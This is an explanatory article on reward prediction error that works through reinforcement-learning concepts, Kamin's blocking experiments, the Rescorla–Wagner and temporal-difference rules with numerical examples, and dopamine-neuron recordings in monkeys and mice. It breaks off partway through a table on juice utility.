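# Reward prediction error: what it signals in dopamine neurons and in trained reinforcement-learning systems

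## Reward, value, policy and learning from error

A reward prediction error (RPE) is the difference between the value of the outcome a learner obtains and the value it predicted. It is positive when the outcome is better than predicted, negative when it is worse, and zero when the prediction was right, however good the outcome. Psychologists developed the idea around 1970 to explain why animals sometimes learn almost nothing about a cue that reliably comes before food or shock. Computer scientists built it into learning algorithms in the 1980s. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that many of the brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger long associated with reward, change their firing much as such an error would. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) review this history in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. They consider the hypothesis that dopamine signals RPEs among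 the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though they acknowledge that it is still disputed.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent is in some state s, meaning whatever information it has about its situation. It takes an action a, and one step later it receives a reward r, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. In one of the book's examples, the rewards define a robot's task of collecting empty cans: it receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

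By convention, reward is treated as coming from outside the agent because the agent cannot set it at will, even when it is computed inside the agent's body. In animal experiments, "reward" usually means the juice, food or water that the experimenter delivers. Sutton and Barto doubt that the brain contains a single master signal corresponding to r. They treat r as an abstraction that summarizes the activity of many neural systems.

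An agent that cared only about the next reward would do badly at most tasks, so the quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts as 0.9, and one that comes ten steps after the first counts as about 0.35. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the rewards never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The return from now also equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and much of what follows depends on this property.

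### Policy and value

A policy is the agent's rule for behaving. Written π(a|s), it gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy from there. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect if it starts in s, takes action a, and only then goes back to following the policy. The two fit together simply, since V(s) is the average of the Q(s,a), with each action weighted by how often the policy picks it:

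V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Suppose a thirsty rat stands at a junction in a maze. The left arm gives one drop of water at once, and the trial ends. The right arm leads into an empty corridor, and the rat finds four drops at the far end one step later. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

- Q(junction, left) = 1
- Q(junction, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

A rat that chooses at random has V(junction) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 2.3. A rat that always turns right has V(junction) = 3.6. The maze is the same in both cases, but the values differ because they also depend on the policy. A state's value therefore means little unless we say how the agent will behave from there on.

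The same rat shows the difference between reward, value and error, which people often confuse. Suppose it knows the maze and always turns right. When it enters the corridor, its reward is 0, but the value of being there is 4. At the far end it drinks four drops, so the reward is 4, and the error is 0 because it expected four. If it finds six drops one day, the error is +2. If it finds only one, the reward is still positive, but the error is −3.

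Reward and value can also differ for the same square. In Sutton and Barto's small grid world, an agent moves at random and loses a point each time it bumps into the edge. Any move from one square earns 10 points, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent always lands beside the edge, on a square with a value of −1.3 (10 + 0.9 × −1.3 is about 8.8). Another square earns the agent 5 points and has a value of 5.3, because it leads to a square with a slightly positive value.

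An agent receives rewards from the environment but has to estimate values from experience, and it uses the error to keep revising those estimates. Sutton and Barto therefore distinguish the reward signal from the reinforcement signal, which directs changes in the agent's estimates or policy. In most of the algorithms they cover, the reinforcement signal is an error rather than the reward itself. The best-known version, the temporal-difference error, provides a correction at every step without waiting for the final outcome.

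### Conditioning, and why pairing is not enough

The idea that learning is driven by error came from experiments on animals, before anyone had written an algorithm that learns this way. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that dogs began to salivate at the sound of a metronome after it had sounded shortly before food several times. This process, in which a neutral cue comes to produce a response because of the outcome that follows it, is called classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning. Similarly, when a tone repeatedly precedes a puff of air to the eye, rabbits learn to close an inner eyelid before the puff arrives. With practice, the closure peaks at about the moment the puff is due.

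Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, reported experiments showing that repeatedly presenting a cue and an outcome close together in time is not always enough for an animal to connect them. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Four times in each daily session, a cue came on for three minutes and ended in a half-second electric shock. A rat that has learned that the cue predicts a shock stops pressing while the cue is on. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means that the cue has no effect, and a ratio near 0 means that the rat has almost stopped pressing. The cue was a noise, an overhead light, or both together. At the end, Kamin tested the rats with the light alone.

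| Training before the test | Times the light preceded shock | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | 8 | .05 |
| Noise, 16 trials; then noise and light together, 8 trials | 8 | .45 |
| Noise only, 24 trials | 0 | .44 |
| Noise and light together, 8 trials; then noise, 16 trials | 8 | .25 |

The groups in the first two rows both saw the light come before shock eight times, at the same interval and with the same shock. Rats with no earlier training learned to fear the light almost completely. Rats that had already learned about the noise behaved like those in the third row, which had never seen the light before the test. Their earlier learning had blocked the new learning, so the effect is called blocking. The group in the last row was used to check whether the extra noise trials themselves, or the lapse of time, might explain the failure to learn.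 These rats had just as many noise trials, but after the compound, and had four days in which to forget. They still showed more fear of the light than the blocked rats did.

Kamin's data ruled out the simple form of his first explanation, that the blocked rats had failed to notice the light. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 on the first trial with the light added, so the light did disturb them. When he left out the shock on the compound trials, rats immediately used the light to tell the safe trials from the dangerous ones. Learning about the light seemed to depend on whether it provided new information. Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light largely abolished blocking (the ratio fell to .14), while a 4-milliamp shock throughout left most of it in place (.36). The change in the shock, rather than its strength as such,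 restored learning. Kamin concluded that an animal learns from an outcome only if the outcome in some sense surprises it.

Blocking was not quite total. When Kamin used a more sensitive test, measuring how fast the rats later learned about the light by itself, he found a small amount of earlier learning, all of which seemed to date from the first compound trial. The results also don't settle the mechanism. Kamin admitted that a rat might notice the light once, find it redundant, and ignore it from then on. Blocking would then reflect a loss of attention to the cue rather than a change in the outcome's power to produce learning. Blocking does show that pairing a cue with an outcome is not sufficient for learning. The outcome in these experiments was a shock, but Kamin mentions very similar results from his laboratory with pigeons and food.

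### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into arithmetic. Each cue has an associative strength V, a number for how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α(R − V_total)

where R is the strength of association that the outcome can support (in effect, how big the outcome is), V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate that depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The bracket is the prediction error. Let R be 1 and let the light start at zero. On the first compound trial the two groups then differ as follows:

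- Noise already learned: ΔV_light = α(1 − (1 + 0)) = 0
- Noise not learned: ΔV_light = α(1 − (0 + 0)) = α

This is blocking, and it occurs because the rule compares the outcome with the summed strength of all the cues present. Earlier rules also had an error term, but they compared the outcome with the strength of each cue separately, so the light would gain α in both cases. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also accounts for the exceptions to blocking. A bigger shock raises R above the prediction and makes the error positive again. Incomplete training on the noise leaves some error for the light to reduce, which fits Kamin's finding that the amount of blocking grows smoothly with the amount of prior training. If the outcome stops coming, R is 0, the error turns negative, and the association fades. Sutton and Barto point out that engineers already had essentially the same formula, the least-mean-squares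 rule of 1960, for fitting a line to data.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule's main gap is that it ignores time within a trial. It treats each trial as a single event, so it can't represent which cue came first, how long each lasted, or when the animal should respond. Another of Pavlov's experiments shows the problem. Once a dog had learned that the metronome meant food, Pavlov's assistant showed it a black square and then sounded the metronome, without giving any food. Within ten such trials the dog salivated at the square. The rule predicts the opposite. Because there was no food, R is 0, while the metronome makes V_total positive, so the square should end up with a negative strength. To predict the dog's response, a rule must divide the trial into moments and let the metronome's prediction stand in for food at the moment the metronome sounds. Dudhabhate and Costa list another failure, latent inhibition,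 in which showing an animal a cue with no consequence slows later learning about it.

### Dopamine neurons, and how to record and control them

In the brain, the leading candidate for carrying this kind of error is a small population of cells, the dopamine neurons. *Exploring dopamine as the master regulator of brain circuitry* puts their number in humans at about 400,000. The relevant ones lie in two neighbouring midbrain clusters, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area (VTA). According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023), substantia nigra neurons project mainly to the dorsal striatum, a deep structure that plays a large part in selecting actions, while VTA neurons project mainly to the ventral striatum, or nucleus accumbens, which is more involved in reward. The VTA also projects to the prefrontal cortex, amygdala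 and hippocampus, but its densest projection is to the accumbens, according to *State of the Art in Sub-Phenotyping Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*.

The output fibre of a single dopamine neuron makes roughly 500,000 contacts, according to Sutton and Barto. In the striatum, many of these contacts sit beside the points where fibres from the cortex arrive, so dopamine is well placed to strengthen or weaken connections that have just been active. This wiring suits a signal that has to reach very many connections at once, as an error in a learning algorithm does. But the wiring does not show what information the signal carries, and not all groups of dopamine neurons respond alike.

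The oldest way to find out what dopamine neurons signal is to lower a fine electrode next to a cell and record its spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons send signals. This captures phasic activity, meaning short bursts and dips, as distinct from the slow background rate. Wolfram Schultz's group used electrodes in monkeys to make the recordings that first suggested a prediction error. However, an electrode does not show what kind of cell it is recording, and only about 60% of neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) make dopamine. Bech and colleagues explain that experimenters can identify these neurons in a mouse by using genetic methods to put a light-sensitive protein, channelrhodopsin, into dopamine neurons only. A cell that fires promptly when blue light flashes must then be a dopamine neuron.

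Dopamine release is also distinct from spiking and may vary from one target region to another. Voltammetry measures release by detecting dopamine electrochemically at a tiny electrode. Another method, now very common, uses fluorescent sensors, which are proteins made by joining a dopamine receptor to a fluorescent protein that brightens when dopamine binds. An optical fibre in the brain picks up the light. These sensors can miss dopamine, so a flat trace does not prove that none was present. Roshgadol, Chouinard and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitive dLight3 for imaging broad-spectrum dopamine events across brain regions*, compared an earlier sensor with two new ones in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region with a sparse dopamine supply. When mice received a tail shock, both new sensors showed a clear rise, but the earlier one detected nothing.

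Recordings can show only that dopamine activity correlates with errors. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that nearly all the early evidence was correlational because nobody could control dopamine neurons selectively and at the right moment. Optogenetics made this possible by using light to switch the cells on through the protein channelrhodopsin or silence them through halorhodopsin. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, used light to imitate the natural burst of about 200 milliseconds in mice and found it sufficient to reinforce an action. Other experimenters used Kamin's design in rats and triggered a burst when a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about the cue, which blocking would otherwise have prevented.

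Sutton and Barto are convinced by such results that bursts of dopamine activity can drive learning, but note that none of the stimulation experiments they review shows that the natural signal is specifically a temporal-difference error. An artificial burst could cause an animal to learn even if natural bursts represented some other quantity.

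## The temporal-difference error worked through step by step

The Rescorla–Wagner rule compares prediction with outcome once per trial. The temporal-difference (TD) error makes a comparison at every step, and it follows from the definition of value. Value is the average return, so the relation between one return and the next must also hold, on average, between the values of successive states:

V(s) = average of [r + γV(s′)]

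Here s′ is the state that follows s, and the average covers everything the policy and the environment might do next. True values satisfy this equation in every state, but estimates usually don't. The amount by which a single step departs from it is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term, V(s), is what the learner predicted in s. The first two terms together are a better-informed prediction of the same quantity, because they use the reward r and the next state s′, which the learner didn't know in s. So δ is the error in V(s), but the learner can compute it only on reaching s′.

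Take the rat at the junction again, with γ at 0.9. If it always turns right, the junction is worth 3.6 and the corridor 4, so entering the corridor gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0. If it chooses at random, the junction is worth only 2.3. A right turn then gives 3.6 − 2.3 = +1.3, and a left turn gives 1 − 2.3 = −1.3. These values are all correct, yet neither error is zero. They cancel only on average. (Each error also equals the amount by which that turn beats or falls short of the rat's average, which is why a TD error can serve as an estimate of an action's advantage.)

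### Learning a guess from a guess

The learner uses the error to correct the value of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error each update corrects. A TD learner moves V(s) toward r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is itself an estimate. Computer scientists call this use of one estimate to update another bootstrapping. A learner could instead wait until the episode is over, add up the rewards, and move V(s) toward the return that actually followed.

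Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal account of temporal-difference (TD) methods. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used one in 1959, adjusting its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of the next, but nobody had explained why this worked. Sutton's opening example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A TD method raises its prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. A conventional method has to store the week's predictions until Saturday, then raises or lowers them all depending on whether it rained.

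A later estimate can be a better learning target than the final outcome, as Sutton shows with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the new position as a winning one, because the only game that included it was a win. A TD method would rate it about as bad as the position it led to, which is probably right, because the win came from luck later in the game and the bad position's estimated 10% chance of winning already averages over such luck.

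The same example shows how TD learning can fail. Suppose the bad position usually loses but always wins when the player arrives from the new one. The TD method will then undervalue the new position, because it relies on the bad position's value, which mixes two different situations. Bootstrapping works well only if the current state contains whatever matters for the future, a condition called the Markov property. Sutton proved that for processes that have this property and eventually end, the simplest TD method converges on average to the correct predictions if the learning rate is small enough and the description of each state is sufficiently distinct from the others.

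### A cue, a wait and a reward

The smallest useful example has two states. A cue C comes on at an unpredictable moment, a waiting state W follows, and then a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let all values start at 0. The state before the cue keeps the value 0 throughout. There are three errors to compute on each trial:

- At the cue: δ = V(C) − 0
- At the wait: δ = V(W) − V(C), which corrects V(C)
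- At the reward: δ = 1 − V(W), which corrects V(W)

| Trial | V(C) at start | V(W) at start | Error at cue | Error at wait | Error at reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Learned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, reward omitted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the reward is completely unexpected, and half of the error is added to V(W). On the second trial W already has a value, so reaching the wait produces a positive error even though no reward arrives there. That error raises V(C), so on the third trial the cue also produces an error. By the tenth trial the error is 0.98 at the cue and about 0.002 at the reward.

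The errors on each rewarded trial add up to 1 because, when γ is 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward minus the value of the state before the cue. Learning therefore moves the error earlier in the trial without changing the total. The error stops at the cue because nothing earlier predicts the cue. If a bell always rang just before the cue, the error would move to the bell.

If the reward is omitted once the learner has come to expect it, the error at the usual reward time is 0 − 1 = −1. The error is negative because the learner moves from a state worth 1 to a state worth 0 without receiving anything. The errors over the trial now sum to 0, because this −1 cancels the +1 at the cue.

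### Discounting and the slope of value

With γ at 0.9 instead of 1, the cue ends up with a value of 0.9 and the waiting state with a value of 1. The error at the cue is 0.81, and the errors at the wait and the reward are still 0. So value can rise without producing an error, provided it rises only as fast as discounting requires. If value stays at V without reward, the error at each step is γV − V, or −0.1 when V is 1. The error is negative because value should rise as the reward gets closer.

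The discount factor thus depends on how heavily the computation weighs the present value against the value a moment ago. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for this computation in mice. They used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens that carry the D1 dopamine receptor, treating these cells' activity as a stand-in for value. Dopamine release rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended. During steady stimulation, release settled below its baseline, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. A TD error with γ below 1 fitted these responses better than a pure rate of change did. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from the firing of individual dopamine neurons, so a reward one second away would count for about half as much as an immediate one. Because the patterns of activity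 were artificial, the result concerns how the circuit processes a value-like input, and the estimate may not hold for natural tasks. They mention another study in mice that estimated γ at near 0.9.

### What zero error means

The prediction error of zero at the reward means only that the learner predicted the reward, which is still worth 1. Given a choice between a cue that leads to the reward and one that leads to nothing, the learner would compare their values, 1 and 0, and still choose the first.

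A predicted reward also keeps the prediction in place. If the experimenter omits the reward once after learning, V(W) falls from 1 to 0.5. If the reward returns on the next trial, the errors are 1 at the cue, −0.5 at the wait and +0.5 at the reward. The reward gave no error two trials earlier, but it gives one now because the prediction has fallen.

The error in the table is also zero at the cue on the first trial, but for a different reason. The learner expected nothing before the cue, and the cue did not change that expectation. A large reward that arrives exactly as predicted also produces an error of zero, so distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the reward and the values as well.

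### Second-order conditioning and the order of cues

The temporal-difference error explains Pavlov's black square, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule got wrong. The trained metronome has a value of 1, so moving from the square to the metronome gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. This is the same as if food had arrived, because a rise in value has the same effect on δ as a reward of the same size. With α at 0.5, a single trial raises the square's value to 0.5.

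The absence of food also gives an error of −1 after the metronome, so the metronome's value starts to fall, and the square's value eventually falls too. With a lower learning rate of 0.1, the square's value peaks at about 0.39 after nine or ten trials and then declines. Animals show the same rise and fall, which makes second-order conditioning hard to demonstrate unless the experimenter mixes in trials where food still follows the original cue.

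TD learning also makes blocking depend on when the new cue starts. The TD model of conditioning adds up the strengths of all the cues present, as Rescorla and Wagner did, so it still predicts that a trained cue will block a new one that starts at the same time. But suppose the new cue starts earlier and both stay on until the reward. Let the reward and the trained cue's strength both be 1, and ignore discounting. When the trained cue comes on, value jumps from 0 to 1, and the error of +1 strengthens the new cue, the only one present just before. The two cues together now predict more than the reward delivers, so the error at the reward is negative and both lose strength. Each time the trained cue comes on, only the new cue regains strength. Over many trials, the new cue takes over the whole prediction and the trained cue loses its strength.

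The model predicted this effect before anyone had observed it. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed the prediction in 1987 using the eyelid response in rabbits. They noted that models without a TD error have considerable difficulty explaining their results.

### Eligibility traces

In the table, information about the reward moves back by only one state per trial. With ten waiting states instead of one, the cue would produce no error at all until the twelfth trial. Eligibility traces remove this delay. A trace is a temporary record of how recently the learner visited a state. Each visit adds 1 to that state's trace, e(s), which then shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Every error now corrects all recently visited states at once, in proportion to their traces:

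V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

This family of methods, called TD(λ), ranges from bootstrapping at λ = 0 to learning from the final outcome at λ = 1. With λ at 0, only the state just left has a trace, which gives the simple method used so far. With λ at 1 and no discounting, the trace doesn't fade within a trial. Sutton proved that when predictions are weighted sums of features and the learner applies its corrections at the end of each sequence, TD(1) makes the same changes as the least-mean-squares rule trained on the final outcome. TD(1) can compute those changes step by step, without storing every prediction until the end.

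In the cue-wait-reward example, the first trial gives the same errors whatever λ is. The next two trials differ:

| λ | Trial 2: cue, wait, reward | Trial 3: cue, wait, reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.75, 0, 0.25 |

With λ at 1, the error shrinks at the reward and grows at the cue, and there is never an error during the wait between them. With ten waiting states and λ at 0.9, the cue already produces an error of 0.17 on the second trial. TD learning predicts a gradual backward shift only when traces are short or absent, so an experiment that fails to find one does not rule out TD learning in general. *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* mentions a study of rats in which dopamine responses appeared directly at the start of the cue, as models with traces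 predict.

Long traces make predictions more sensitive to the chance variation that bootstrapping averages out. Sutton measured this with a random walk along seven states. Each walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it reached one end, and the learner had to predict the chance of finishing on the right. From the five inner states, the true chances are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared the learned predictions with the true chances. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error. With a single pass through each set, the best λ was about 0.3, since TD(0) had too little time to pass information back. In both experiments λ = 1 did worst. Learning from outcomes gives the best possible fit to the walks already seen, but with only ten walks it also fits their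 chance variation.

### How time and states change the prediction

The example assumed that the learner could tell the waiting state from the cue. In a real experiment, a light may stay on for several seconds, and the modeller has to decide which states the animal distinguishes during that time. The most influential choice, according to *SSCC TD*, is the complete serial compound, which treats a stimulus as a series of separate components, each active for one time step. This in effect gives the learner a perfect clock that starts with the cue. At the opposite extreme, the learner has a single feature that is on whenever the light is on.

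The choice also affects whether the error at a reliable reward falls to zero. Suppose the light stays on for ten steps, a reward of 1 always comes at the end, and γ is 0.9. With the clock, value climbs from 0.39 at the first step to 1 at the last, and the reward produces no error. With the single feature, value has to be the same at all ten steps. If the learning rate is small, it settles at about 0.53, where the errors over a whole trial sum to zero. Each step of waiting then gives an error of about −0.05, and the reward gives +0.47 on every trial, however long training goes on. The error persists because the learner can't predict the reward's timing from the states it has, even though that timing never varies.

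Neither extreme realistically describes an animal's brain. A compromise uses microstimuli, which are overlapping internal signals that the cue sets off one after another. Later signals are weaker and more spread out in time, so the learner can time a reward, but less precisely when the wait is long. In simulations with a reward 25 steps after the cue, the prediction after 200 trials came close to the perfect clock's rising curve.

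The representation also determines what should happen when a reward comes early. In the two-state example after learning, γ and both values are 1. Suppose the reward now arrives one step early, as the learner leaves the cue.

- If the clock keeps running, the learner enters W as usual. The error is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 when the reward arrives and −1 at its usual time.
- If the reward resets the clock, the learner goes straight to the end of the trial. The error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and there is no negative error later.

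The reward, the learned values and the formula for δ are the same in both cases. Suri and Schultz proposed a model in 1999 in which a reward cancels the sequence of internal signals started by the cue. When the activity of dopamine neurons differs from what a particular TD model predicts, the modeller may therefore have assumed the wrong states, and the TD error itself may still be right. This freedom to choose the states also makes the general hypothesis harder to refute, unless an experiment gives independent evidence about which states the animal distinguishes.

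## Dopamine responses to cues, expected rewards and omitted rewards

The temporal-difference (TD) error rises and falls at particular moments in a trial, so researchers can compare it with the firing of neurons. Schultz, Dayan and Montague made this comparison in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), using recordings that Schultz's group had collected from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys over the previous decade.

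In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared. By then the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come. More than a second had passed since the light came on, and no outside event marked that moment, so the dip must depend on an internal record of time.

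The table compares these responses with the errors of a TD learner that does not discount and for which the juice is worth 1.

| Event | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice that nothing predicted | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light, as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Dip |

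Once the light predicted the juice, the dopamine neurons stopped responding to the juice, so they were not signalling reward itself. Their firing also did not last from the light until the juice came, as it would have if they signalled value.

Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. The neurons responded similarly to a morsel of apple and to juice, so their firing did not indicate which reward the animal had received. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salty water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts. New stimuli also triggered bursts, usually for only a few presentations. The simple TD error does not explain these responses to novelty.

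The recordings came before the theory, so a good fit was partly to be expected. Later experiments that could have contradicted the theory provide stronger evidence.

### Early and late rewards

Schultz's laboratory trained two monkeys to choose between two pictures. A monkey that touched the lever below the correct picture received 0.15 ml of apple juice one second later. With unfamiliar pictures, 33 of 66 neurons responded to the juice during the first trials. With familiar pictures, only 8 of the 66 did. The response faded quickly when a monkey learned a pair quickly, and lasted for tens of trials when the monkey learned slowly.

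The experimenters then changed when the juice arrived after familiar pictures. When it came half a second late, 9 of 14 neurons dipped at the usual time and 8 fired when the juice arrived, as expected of a TD error. When it came half a second early, 6 of 8 neurons fired at once and did not dip at the usual time.

The response to early juice is harder to explain. In the earlier two-state example, which left out discounting, a learner whose clock kept running showed a dip at the usual time, and one whose clock was reset showed no error. At the γ of 0.53 per second that Campbell and colleagues estimated in mice, juice worth 1 on delivery is worth about 0.73 half a second beforehand, so delivering it half a second early gives an error of 1 − 0.73 = +0.27. The results therefore fit a TD learner that discounts and resets its clock. Schultz and colleagues' equations include the discount factor but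 not the reset.

Imprecise timing would also leave some prediction error when the juice comes early. Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz (2008), in *The temporal precision of reward prediction in dopamine neurons*, found that the timing of the error signal becomes less precise as the delay between cue and reward grows. A model with overlapping microstimuli also loses precision over longer delays, but a model with a perfect clock does not.

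### Blocked cues

In Kamin's blocking experiments, rats learned almost nothing about a light that accompanied a noise they had already been trained on. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, adapted this design for monkeys. They first gave juice after picture A but not after picture B. They then paired A with a new picture, X, and B with another, Y, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y therefore preceded juice equally often, but only the juice after B and Y was unexpected.

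When the experimenters later showed X and Y alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation of juice for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 after X. Of 85 neurons, 39 responded only to Y, none only to X, 16 to both pictures and 30 to neither. The monkeys looked at X, as they did at the other pictures, so they had not failed to see it.

The firing at the time of the juice was also consistent with neurons signaling prediction error. While the monkeys were learning about the pairs, 19 of 38 neurons fired at the juice after the pair B and Y, compared with 9 after the pair A and X. When Y appeared alone and no juice followed, 30 of the 85 neurons reduced their firing, compared with only one after X. The experimenters occasionally gave juice after X, and all three neurons tested this way fired.

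The 16 neurons that responded to X do not necessarily contradict this account, since 13 of them had also responded to B before it had ever preceded juice. Waelti and colleagues suggest that these neurons generalized from a similar-looking picture that did predict juice. This explanation is plausible because surprising juice after B still produced a strong burst, which should not happen if the neurons' response to B reflected a prediction of juice.

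### Probability

Without discounting, a cue that leads to a reward of 1 with probability p has a learned value of p. The error should be p at the cue, 1 − p if the reward comes and −p if it doesn't. An uncertain reward should therefore keep producing errors however long training lasts.

Schultz's laboratory tested this with two monkeys and five pictures, which signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice two seconds later. The responses of 188 neurons changed in the predicted directions. A straight line across the five probabilities accounted for 97% of the variation in the average response to juice in one monkey and 92% in the other. Responses to the pictures also rose with probability, but fit a straight line less closely (80% and 69%). After thousands of trials, the neurons still fired when uncertain juice arrived. Dips in firing when juice was omitted tended to deepen as its probability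 rose, but with so few data points the trend was not statistically reliable. Some neurons also fired faster and faster while the monkey waited for an uncertain reward. These equations do not predict this slower kind of activity.

### The size of the error

Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, asked what dopamine neurons compare each reward with. Monkeys had to move their eyes to a target at the right time, with no signal for when that was. Within the rewarded period, later movements earned more water, from 0.2 ml upward in steps of 0.02 ml. The experimenters moved the rewarded period about every 100 trials, so the monkeys kept getting rewards of different sizes.

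A learner that corrects its prediction by a fraction α of each error ends up predicting a weighted average of past rewards:

V = αR₁ + α(1 − α)R₂ + α(1 − α)²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the previous reward, R₂ the one before that, and so on. If α is 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ... Without assuming this pattern, Bayer and Glimcher used linear regression to find which weighted combination of the current reward and the previous ten best predicted each neuron's firing. The current reward had a large positive weight, and earlier rewards had negative weights that shrank with age and disappeared after six or seven trials. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons they analysed, though on average it explained only 29% of the trial-to-trial variation in a neuron's firing.

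When outcomes were much worse than expected, the firing of dopamine neurons no longer matched the size of the prediction error, because it had already fallen to zero in the measured interval. The neurons normally fired about 5 times a second, and an unexpected reward raised this to about 26 times a second for 150 milliseconds. A burst could therefore add about three spikes in that time, while a dip could remove less than one.

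Bayer and Glimcher suggested that another system might signal negative errors. Alternatively, the length of the dip may matter. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* argues that measurements must include the whole dip because its depth has such a narrow range. In the picture-choice task, dips lasted about 400 milliseconds, much longer than a typical burst. Chemical measurements of dopamine release have also shown roughly symmetrical changes for positive and negative errors, so target regions may receive more information about bad outcomes than counting spikes over a short period suggests.

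The size of the error did not predict how the monkeys changed the timing of their next eye movement. They had practised the task heavily and seemed to use their own strategy, changing their timing most after a trial with no reward. A neural error signal can therefore persist when it has little visible influence on behaviour.

### Juice and utility

So far, the reward r has stood for an amount of juice or water, but twice as much juice need not be worth twice as much to a monkey. Economists use utility to mean the subjective value that choices reveal, and marginal utility to mean the extra utility from a little more of something. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured utility in two monkeys by letting them choose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a guaranteed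 0.76 ml and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so the utility of 0.76 ml must lie halfway between the utilities of 0.1 and 1.2 ml. The experimenters repeated the procedure with new gambles built from these amounts to draw a full utility curve. In both monkeys, the curve was steepest in the middle, so an extra drop added the most utility at intermediate amounts.

They then recorded from 83 neurons while the monkeys received the results of three gambles without making a choice. Each gamble's two outcomes were equally likely and 0.3 ml apart, so the larger one was 0.15 ml above the average.

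| Gamble | Average | Error in juice if the larger amount comes | Size of the neural response in monkey A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | +0.15 ml | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | +0.15 ml | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | +0.15 ml | 0.6 |

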